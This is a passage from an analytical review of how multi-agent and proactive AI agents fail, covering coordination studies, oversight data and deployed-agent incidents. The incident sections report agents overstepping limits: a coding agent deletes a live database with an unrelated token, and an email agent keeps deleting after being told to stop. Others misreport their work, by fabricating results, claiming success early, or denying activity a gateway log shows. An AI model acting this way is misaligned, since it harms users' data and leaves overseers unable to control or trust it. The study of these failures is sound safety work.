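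Giving each agent its own files can fail too, because agents also depend on things they only read. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example with two agents on a group of servers. One had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version, and the other had to make a trial copy of one of those services. The copying agent read the version number before the repair, and the repairing agent listed the services before the copy existed. Neither changed anything the other was responsible for, and both reported success, but the new copy ran the faulty version.

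The researchers compared ways to prevent such errors on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials each:

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times as fast | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks on everything an agent reads or changes | 1.04 times as fast | Agents got stuck waiting for each other 0.81 times per trial |
| Restart an agent after a conflict | 0.93 times as fast | Token costs rose to 1.83 times the original |
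| Tell an agent when something it has read changes | 1.4 times as fast | In 5% of trials, the agent misjudged whether the change mattered |

The researchers designed every pair to conflict, so agents would do much better than 13% on ordinary work. The comparison still confirms that locks are awkward for slow agents, which also read far more than they need. Notification lets an agent keep working and correct only the affected part. In the example, the second agent changed the version in its copy.

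Notification works less well for actions that nobody can undo. For emails and payments, Lyu and colleagues make an agent wait until every agent ahead of it has finished. This is reasonable when agents finish within minutes, but an always-on agent may leave a task open for weeks. A practical system would need to let claims expire and recheck the facts before resuming a task.

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) lets coding agents claim files, report their status and broadcast messages while editing a shared project. With models that ran reliably in the system, pairs of agents abandoned fewer tasks than single agents did. The main test covered only four programming tasks, but it supports the view that extra agents help more when they know what the others are doing. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) points out that two changes can merge cleanly as text and still make the program fail, so somebody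 has to test the combined result.

### Shared memory with scope, dates and sources

Shared memory can reduce these problems if agents can tell who wrote a note, when it was written, whom it is for and whether something has replaced it. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a commercial service called MemClaw that stores this information with each note. It is meant to prevent four failures:

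- An agent reads notes that it should not see.
- An agent keeps using an old fact after another has updated it.
- Two contradictory facts both remain current.
- Nobody can trace where a fact came from.

The service did best at tracing notes to their sources. In a test of 50 chains of four notes, each based on the one before, it identified every note and its writer correctly. If the first note later turns out to be false, this record shows which others to check. It can also show when several notes that seem to confirm each other came from the same source.

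Limits on which notes an agent could read were less reliable. An agent with access only to its own group's notes could open another group's note if it had the identifier, because the service checked the agent's identity but not its group. The company fixed this the next day, and the service refused all 36 later attempts. In another test, searches for one group's notes returned notes from other groups in 72 of 164 cases. Those searches used a key that was valid for the whole organisation, so an agent with a narrower key might not have seen the same notes.

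The service also rejected some corrections it was supposed to store. For example, the note "The program runs in region B" is worded so much like the older note "The program runs in region A" that a filter may reject it as a duplicate before the service checks for contradictions. The filter rejected 206 of 400 notes in this test, partly because the test sentences were repetitive. In all 90 cases where the filter accepted both notes, the service marked the older one as outdated.

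Margalit and colleagues tested their own service without comparing it with another, and they tested the storage but not the agents. They did report the service's faults openly. A date helps only if the agent considers it, and a note with a named writer and a recent date can still be wrong. Before an important action, the agent should recheck the fact against its source.

### Limits across a whole group

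Some limits apply to the agents' combined actions. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives the example of two agents with a shared budget of 10. Each sees that nothing has been spent and spends 6, which is within the budget, but together they spend 12. Better checks by each agent cannot prevent this if neither can see the other's spending. The agents need either a shared ledger that approves each expense or separate quotas that add up to 10. Quotas are simpler, but an agent that runs out cannot use what another has left.

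Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could spend up to $50,000 on an order, and the firm could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A sudden price rise then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order stayed within the $50,000 limit, but the group exceeded the firm's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same overall limit, the factor was 48.

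A shared budget kept losses within the limit in every run. Before each order, it reserved enough money to cover the likely loss and blocked the order if the total would be too high. Stopping the agents only after losses appeared let the group's losses slightly exceed the limit even with instant information, and reach 2.2 times the limit with a long delay.

The protection also blocked useful work. Only 14% of the orders prompted by the price rise went through, and ordinary orders then had to wait until the budget was renewed. The system also depended on good estimates of what the firm could recover. The group exceeded the limit in 32% of runs when the estimated losses were half what they should have been, and in 59% when the price rise also made refunds much less likely.

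These were simple simulated buyers, not language models, but records of real models support the concern about simultaneous mistakes. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined tests in which agents with different tasks encountered the same hostile instruction, and on average 84% of the agents took the same outside action. A firm therefore should not estimate the risk from 50 agents as if they made mistakes independently.

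Agents' spending is fairly easy to add up, but some harmful combinations of actions have no obvious total to check. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that includes it in a report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. Each step might look normal to the agent performing it. OpenAgentFlow sends all agents' actions through one checkpoint, which keeps its own history of the session and can recognise the payroll data when the sales agent tries to send it.

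On 1,220 recorded actions from a public benchmark, the system caught 96.6% of the unsafe actions and wrongly interfered with 2.0% of the safe ones. When the same language model checked every action by itself, it caught 98.6% of the unsafe actions but interfered with 11.4% of the safe ones. The benchmark mostly covers agents misled by hostile text, so these results do not show how well the system would handle two honest agents with incompatible instructions.

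The checkpoint also covers only actions that pass through it. In the conflict over the server, some agents started programs that kept acting on their own. A checkpoint could block the command that starts such a program, but once the program was running, it could continue without passing through the checkpoint again.

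## What records of real use and failed runs show

In the experiments so far, researchers created the problems they studied, for example by removing evidence from a message or giving three agents the same server. Records of real work show what happens when nobody arranges the problem, but they contain only what someone logged or reported. Most of these records cover programming, and most of the agents in them were acting on a request a person had just made.

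### How long agents work alone

In programming tools, a turn starts when the agent begins work on a user's message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on turns in Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs.

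| Measure in Claude Code | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| One turn in a thousand lasts longer than | 45 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | About 4.5% |
| How often the agent stops to ask | More often than users interrupt | About 3% of turns |

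In a typical turn, the user sees the result within a minute. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for help. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since only 13% of the stops Anthropic examined were to clarify a vague request, while others were to offer a choice between approaches or request a missing password. The difference matters for proactive agents because an agent working at night has to notice for itself that it should stop.

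### Why fewer approvals need not mean weaker oversight

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often. Anthropic concludes that they were moving from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in.

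Developers describe their own habits in much the same way. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). These errors are hard to see in a prompt about a single command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that developers start overseeing the agent when they configure it and plan the task, and continue as they verify the work.

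Data from larger groups of users also suggest approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The 97% alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. But in an experiment Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when that prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

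Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces most prompts. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the classifier is better than constant prompts but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the classifier stops hostile instructions.

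Removing permission prompts that people would have approved anyway reduces protection only slightly if they can still see the work and stop it. But the evidence that experienced users watch the work and step in comes from interactive sessions, where the user was probably nearby. Interruptions may also have increased because experienced users attempted harder tasks. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

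Longer tasks also seem to get less supervision. Anthropic examined individual tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### Errors that developers caught

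In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions, 5,785 of them from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A language model identified and classified 16,118 such moments, and human experts checked samples of the results.

In 90.5% of the episodes, the error only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In another 8.4%, it caused damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation.

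The damage stayed this low partly because people were watching. Only 1,504 episodes in the logs include a fix. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the error after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues therefore warn that agents working for long periods in the background are unlikely to be as safe.

The errors would also be hard to spot from a final report. In 38% of the episodes the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 23% it misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Errors per message fell over time, but both kinds made up a growing share of the errors that remained.

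An agent lost earlier context in only 4.3% of the episodes, although experiments produce this problem easily. The sessions were short, with a median of one to eight user messages depending on the tool, so context had little time to go out of date. The cause was also unclear in 27% of episodes.

A session was more likely to have an error if the previous session on the same project had at least one (52%, compared with 34% after a session without errors). This does not prove that one error led to the next, because some projects are harder than others.

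### How 95 runs failed

Developers may notice and object to an error long after the agent made it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced failures back to their source. In their introductory example, an agent working in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

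Their main study covers 95 other failed runs by six multi-agent systems. All but seven come from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams of agents try to answer questions by searching the web and running code. For each run, they identify the earliest error that led to the failure.

In the Who&When runs, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Another 67% of the run typically passed before the failure became visible. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search that the agent never made. In 10 runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents never received the real question.

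In 68 runs (72%), the agents had seen or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of those runs no agent mentioned this evidence, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. Together, these are 88% of the 68 runs. In one case, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

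Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), and agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Only four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents soon got stuck again.

Agents sometimes recover from errors, but the study leaves out any error that an agent fully corrected, because the collections contain only failed runs and the study records only errors that led to the failure. In 11 runs, the study placed the fatal error later than the step that human labellers had blamed. In most of those runs, the agents had repaired the earlier error and then failed because of another one.

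### Which controls could have reached the errors

A common way to recover from a failure is to restore the agent to a state saved before the error. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared records, which restoring one agent does not correct.

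They also judged which other controls could have observed the error and acted on it. Each percentage is a share of all 95 runs, and more than one control could count for the same run.

| Control | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent reviewer that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
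| A rule that stops runs that are making no progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |

The independent reviewer scores highest because it would examine evidence the agents ignored, which a reviewer reading only their summary would miss. Recording sources would have helped in fewer runs, but it was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other control, mostly because it would have exposed fabrications. Checking beliefs against the outside world is probably more important than these figures suggest for an agent that resumes old work, because its notes may have been correct when it wrote them but be out of date now.

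These figures are judgements that Claude, a language model, made from reading the runs. Nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place, and no people annotated a sample for comparison. In the Who&When runs, Claude's choice of the first error was within one step of the human label 59% of the time, although the two labels answer slightly different questions. The runs were benchmark tasks that didn't change any outside system, so the study can't show how agents recover after sending an email or making a payment.

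A text search, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, showed that a content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by the Magentic-One system. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those 25 failures. People can therefore fix the wrong part of a system even when they have a complete record.

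### Drift and spreading authority

Most of these runs are too short to show how an agent's behaviour or authority changes over months. Public incident reports sometimes show this. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026, taken from two public databases and checked against the linked news reports. It defines "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and a car on autopilot. In 453 incidents a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and in the other 242 the system took the lead.

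They sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and one incident can belong to several. Two of the types concern the risks of agents that carry information and permissions from one task to the next.

The first is drift, an agent's gradual move away from its intended role or from what the user now wants. It appears in 56 incidents, 13 of them with the system in the lead. In one, ChatGPT began calling users by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even when they had switched its memory off. In another, customers gradually persuaded an agent running an office vending business to give its stock away. No single exchange would necessarily have looked alarming, so a reviewer would have to compare the agent's behaviour with its original purpose.

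The second is authority that extends beyond the purpose it was granted for. This appears in 44 incidents, and the system took the lead in 28 of them. Systems with less autonomy usually disclosed private information. Microsoft Copilot, for instance, kept returning saved content from more than 20,000 software projects after their owners had made them private. More autonomous agents used a person's authority for decisions that the person never made, as when a coding agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a required second approval.

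Watching an agent helps only if its actions are slow enough to stop or easy enough to undo. In 60 of the incidents, somebody could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. The system was in the lead in 54 of those 60.

These counts cover only failures that reached the public record, so they don't measure how common each kind is. Journalists favour severe cases and consumer products, and companies rarely publicise errors they catch internally. Incidents involving more autonomous systems also tend to be more recent, so some differences between the two groups may reflect newer products. The taxonomy leaves out failures that happened entirely between agents, unless they affected people.

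### Memory and handoff faults in open-source projects

Developers' problem reports cover some of those failures between agents. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines 944 reports about several agents working together, selected from 22,848 closed reports in 21 projects. All of them date from before mid-November 2025, and about 13% are requests for new features rather than failures.

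Problems with running and coordinating agents made up 22.0% of the reports, and problems with memory and stored state made up 14.7%. The most common memory problems were lost context (42 reports) and agents working from inconsistent versions of shared information (36). In one project, the second agent in a sequence often could not see what the first had stored. In another, several agents worked in parallel and some of their updates were missing from the final record, similar to the lost-update problem in databases.

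Only 2.6% of the reports concern communication, and about half of those involve badly formatted messages. But Rehman and colleagues count failed handoffs as coordination problems, and these account for 62 reports, more than twice as many as the whole communication category. Developers also report only what they notice. Badly formatted messages often cause visible errors, but messages with missing content usually caused no immediate warning in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

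Some reports also concern permissions. One developer asked why an agent could use tools that belonged to another agent in its group.

### Why there is no failure rate

None of these sources gives both the number of runs by deployed agents and the number that failed, including failures nobody noticed. Researchers would need both numbers to calculate a failure rate.

All 95 runs failed, so there are no successful runs to compare them with. The incident databases and problem reports don't record how often people used each system without trouble. The databases also don't record every failure. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 of the entries their search had passed over and found 23 more qualifying incidents.

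Anthropic can count how often people use its product, but its measures do not identify failures. Users often interrupt an agent because it is slow or because they already have what they need. Anthropic also estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, but an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer, may be what the user wanted.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic classifier. The rates would probably be much lower among all sessions. The comparison between the two groups is also uncertain, because users could choose their own settings and may have done so according to the task.

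Baumann and colleagues know how many sessions they collected and estimate how well each one went, with an average score of 73.2 out of 100. A session entered the collection only if the developer had installed a logging tool and saved their work. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that this favours successful sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions missing from the collection made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

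Tang and colleagues count only errors that a developer objected to, so they would count none for an agent that worked all night with nobody watching, even if it made some.

AgentLogs may reduce the sampling problem because it does not depend on developers installing a logging tool. It contains 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular software projects, nearly all by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Someone would still have to decide which sessions failed, and the result would apply to programming tasks, which are easier to check than most office work.

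## Incidents with deployed agents

Public incident reports cannot supply the missing failure rate, but a well-documented case can show how several weaknesses combined. Five questions make such cases easier to compare: whether the agent started the action itself, whether its context was outdated or incomplete, whether its access was too broad, whether another agent took part, and what limited the damage. (OpenAI's test agents also reached outside systems in 2026, but accidents during testing are a different problem from accidents in everyday use.)

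### How PocketOS lost its database

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder gave a detailed account while the data still seemed lost (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The hosting company, Railway, gave another after recovering it (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Neither was a neutral witness, because Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway had a reputation to protect.

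The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

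The agent then sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the live customer data, and Railway's system carried it out immediately. Crane says this took nine seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Crane says it had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user requested them.

The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest remaining backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some firms that had signed up recently were still paying for PocketOS but had no accounts in the restored database.

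Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, which presumably made the recovery possible. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, so Crane could not tell that they might still exist.

### The token and the 48-hour delay

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave access to everything and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Both may be partly right, because Railway's ordinary tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but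 Abdelwahab listed none limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Even a token created to manage domains and limited to the live environment could presumably have deleted the live volume.

Before the incident, Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. Deletions requested by programs took effect immediately, and automated scripts had long relied on this. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to these requests too, and it now delays the deletion of backups.

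Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough in this case, and it would often be long enough in larger companies too. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Trellix of 600 security chiefs, in which respondents said that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours. But if an always-on agent deletes something on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the 48 hours will have passed.

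### What the agent's "confession" can show

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this reply a confession, and many headlines repeated the word.

When someone asks a model to explain an earlier action, the model generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which in this case included its instructions and evidence that something had gone badly wrong. It can do this without a reliable record of what led to the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about the details for a similar reason.

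Crane's post reproduces only the deletion command and the agent's answer. A full log of the agent's tool calls could confirm that it never checked the volume, but might not show that it guessed. The agent could instead have confused two volumes, or never considered which environment the volume belonged to. The most natural reading is still that it assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, because it was working in staging and deleted live data while trying to fix something else.

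On any of these readings, the agent lacked a fact it needed, and checking which environment used the volume before deleting it would probably have exposed the mistake. The access problem is clearer because it does not depend on the agent's explanation. PocketOS had created the token for one purpose and the agent used it for another, much as coding agents can reuse retained approvals. The case is weaker evidence about resuming old work, because the agent was on an assigned task and only the deletion was unprompted.

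### The instruction to wait

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the agent's context, and Yue reported that the instruction was lost in the process.

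Yue's explanation is plausible because experiments on lost instructions have reproduced this failure, but it is still her own diagnosis. A leftover "be proactive" instruction may also have contributed. Before the incident, she had deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files, and she said afterwards that she might have missed something.

The agent also carried on when Yue tried to stop it from her phone, which a lost instruction does not explain. She had to run to the computer and shut down its processes. The agent may have read her messages and continued anyway, or the software may have held them back until the current run ended. A better model might fix the first problem, but the second requires a stop control that does not depend on the model.

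Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) reported a loss of more than 200 emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives "hundreds", and the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. All four accounts rely on Yue's own report, so they do not corroborate one another. It is also unclear whether she recovered the emails.

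The agent later wrote that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting, and added, "It won't happen again." The saved rule could help if the software reloads it after every summary, but the promise adds no protection because the original instruction was just as explicit.

### The missing television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the premiere of a season of the competition show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had vanished. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season.

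TV4's explanation changed as the story spread. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said no independently acting agent was involved and the main problem was a failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

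The second statement left open the possibility that a person had used an AI tool to delete the files. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* noted that the programme director had not ruled out AI entirely. TV4's final statement ruled AI out, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that the broadcaster has kept the details of its investigation private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AI was involved, or what instructions or permissions an agent might have had.

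The role of backups is less disputed. Because Mastiff's backup of the edit failed, the deletion caused a delay of months. The raw footage survived, so the company can re-edit the season without reshooting it.

### Agents that start work unprompted

In November 2026, a user complained that one of OpenAI's Dots had opened the user's browser unprompted. There is little evidence to examine, but if the complaint is accurate, the incident is closer to the central worry about proactive agents than the PocketOS case, because the agent had no current request.

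A Dot normally works on its own cloud computer, with a separate browser. *OpenAI Dots is a bright companion* (Mathur, 2026) explains that a Dot can also reach a user's own machine if the user allows this through the ChatGPT desktop app. The user may have given that permission earlier and forgotten it. The Dot could also have been following a schedule the user had set, or the software could have malfunctioned. The read-only limit on Dots' background work would not rule this out, since an agent may need to open a web page to read it. A record of what activated the Dot and which permission it used would help distinguish these explanations.

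Better records exist for Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceX's AI division. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands* summarises an investigation by Ars Technica. Over five days, agents on two employees' laptops made 31 requests for data in calendars, email, Slack and GitHub without a command from either user. Some came at night or while a laptop was closed. The requests did not appear in Grok Bot's logs. They came to light through the log of a gateway that the employees' company, NewCore, is developing to sit between agents and the accounts they use.

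One employee told the agent four times to stop acting independently. It replied that it would stop suggesting regular checks, but later made new requests. When the employee asked whether it had used the connected accounts, the agent checked twice and reported that it had not worked overnight. The gateway's log showed that it had, which is a good reason to doubt what agents report about their own behaviour, whether they admit a mistake or deny one.

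Grok Bot's support team told NewCore that the checks were intended, because the agent periodically looks for tasks before anyone asks. A researcher at NewCore said the documentation did not explain that these checks could reach connected applications. An administrator setting to turn the checks off appeared eight days after NewCore first contacted support, but they remain on by default. NewCore has a commercial interest in showing that companies need a gateway. Nobody has reported damage from the requests, but the case shows that an agent can start work unprompted without its user being able to see that work in the product's own records.

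### Access tokens in Muse

An agent's access can also be dangerous when someone else gets it. Researchers found two weaknesses that exposed the tokens of Muse, Meta's consumer agent.

The first flaw came to light about four months before the launch, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. Muse's software trusted any request with a label that only a local program was supposed to add. After Meta moved the system to a new setup, a second program began adding the same label to outside requests. A researcher used this to read conversations and tokens on virtual machines where Meta employees were testing Muse.

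Meta shut down the affected service, fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $300,000. It has not disclosed how many machines were exposed, what the tokens allowed or whether it revoked them. If it did not, anyone who had copied a token might still have been able to use it after the fix.

The second weakness affected the Mac app after the launch. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes how malicious software already running on a user's Mac could redirect the app's dictation traffic and capture the token that controlled the agent. Researcher Patrick Wardle demonstrated the attack by obtaining the location of a linked iPhone. The attacker needed no special permissions from the Mac's operating system because the agent already had access to the phone. Meta removed the vulnerable setting within a day.

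In late September, The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* described another flaw, which could have let an attacker into the virtual machine holding a user's emails and files. Meta responded with a clearer safety warning in the app.

Researchers found all these weaknesses, and their reports do not show that an attacker used them against customers or that Muse itself made a bad decision. The weaknesses matter for proactive agents because an attacker with a stolen token may reach everything the agent can, at hours when its owner expects it to be working alone.

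### Cyera's 188 cases

Security companies have collected many more incidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 188 cases in which autonomous AI systems harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells security products for companies that use AI, so their rules for selecting cases deserve a close look.

The researchers began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. A separate post by Cyera says the sources also included GitHub issues, where users report software problems. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases, 188 of which involved no attacker. The study does not include the prompts or explain what evidence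 a case needed to count as verified.

One passage also defines the 188 cases as those without an attacker, while another defines them as those that directly involved a company's production environment. These definitions should produce different lists, because an agent can harm a company without touching its production systems, and an attacker can cause harm inside them.

The categories contain 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, for a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but this is not stated in the study.

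Several of the examples would not fit a narrower definition of an agent incident. One category includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers. Another includes a chatbot operator that left customer records in a publicly accessible database, which could happen with almost any software. Three cases each involve a bill of exactly $47,000 from agents caught in a loop. Three companies may have lost the same amount, or the collection may include the same story three times.

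The entry on PocketOS is out of date. Halamish and Tokarev state that some of its data was permanently lost, but Railway had already announced a full recovery.

The collection is still useful for identifying kinds of failure. It includes a report of Claude Code deleting large parts of a Windows drive after its user left it unattended for about 40 minutes. In another case, an Amazon agent that was fixing a problem chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live system, which caused an outage of about 13 hours. Both resemble the PocketOS incident closely enough to suggest that it was not a freak accident.

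Other collections reach quite different totals because they use different rules:

- Cyera counts 65 cases of deletion or destroyed code.
- *The 290-report study of agent filesystem misuse* covers 13 agent frameworks and includes 158 confirmed incidents, along with 49 exploits that somebody demonstrated.
- The software company StackGen found at least nine cases since last year in which agents wiped data or destroyed live systems, according to Channel Dive, after analysing almost 180,000 public records.

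Halamish and Tokarev also found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December. They attribute the rise to wider use of autonomous coding agents, which is reasonable because more users would produce more incidents even if each agent became safer. More publicity would also lead more people to report incidents.

### Why some failures become public

Because of reporting bias, reported incidents differ systematically from unreported ones. A deleted database is hard to miss, but people may never notice or report that an agent relied on a cancelled plan. Halamish and Tokarev think leaked secrets and excessive permissions are especially underreported.

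Whether an incident is reported also depends on who suffers the damage. Yue's job made her deleted emails newsworthy, while the same accident in an ordinary office might have ended with a complaint to a colleague. The AI Incident Database still did not create its entry until 18 June, almost four months later, and the entry lists one news report. The OECD's monitor also works from news articles, and research based on such collections has the same gaps. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 incidents from a crowdsourced repository, including cases that caused confirmed harm, posed a risk or drew public criticism.

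News coverage can also include incidents that may not have happened. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* covers a viral claim that the newspaper could not verify, and the original post has since been removed. The Tom's Hardware article on the television case opens by stating that an agent deleted the edit, and gives TV4's denial further down. A database that collected only headlines would probably count both as agent failures.

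Surveys avoid some of this bias by asking companies directly, and they suggest that agent incidents are widespread. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that 65% of organisations in one survey had at least one security incident caused by AI agents in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance questioned 418 IT and security professionals for the survey in January 2026, and the security company Token Security commissioned it, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

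The figure was even higher in the Trellix survey, where 95% of companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident within a year. Help Net Security points out that this figure does not measure how many of the incidents were serious. Companies that had insider incidents attributed an average of 28% of them to AI or autonomous systems, and the rest to people.

Surveys also miss incidents that companies don't know about. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they didn't know they had, and only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents. A forgotten agent that still has its credentials could do the wrong work for months before anyone traced the results to it.

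### The cases compared

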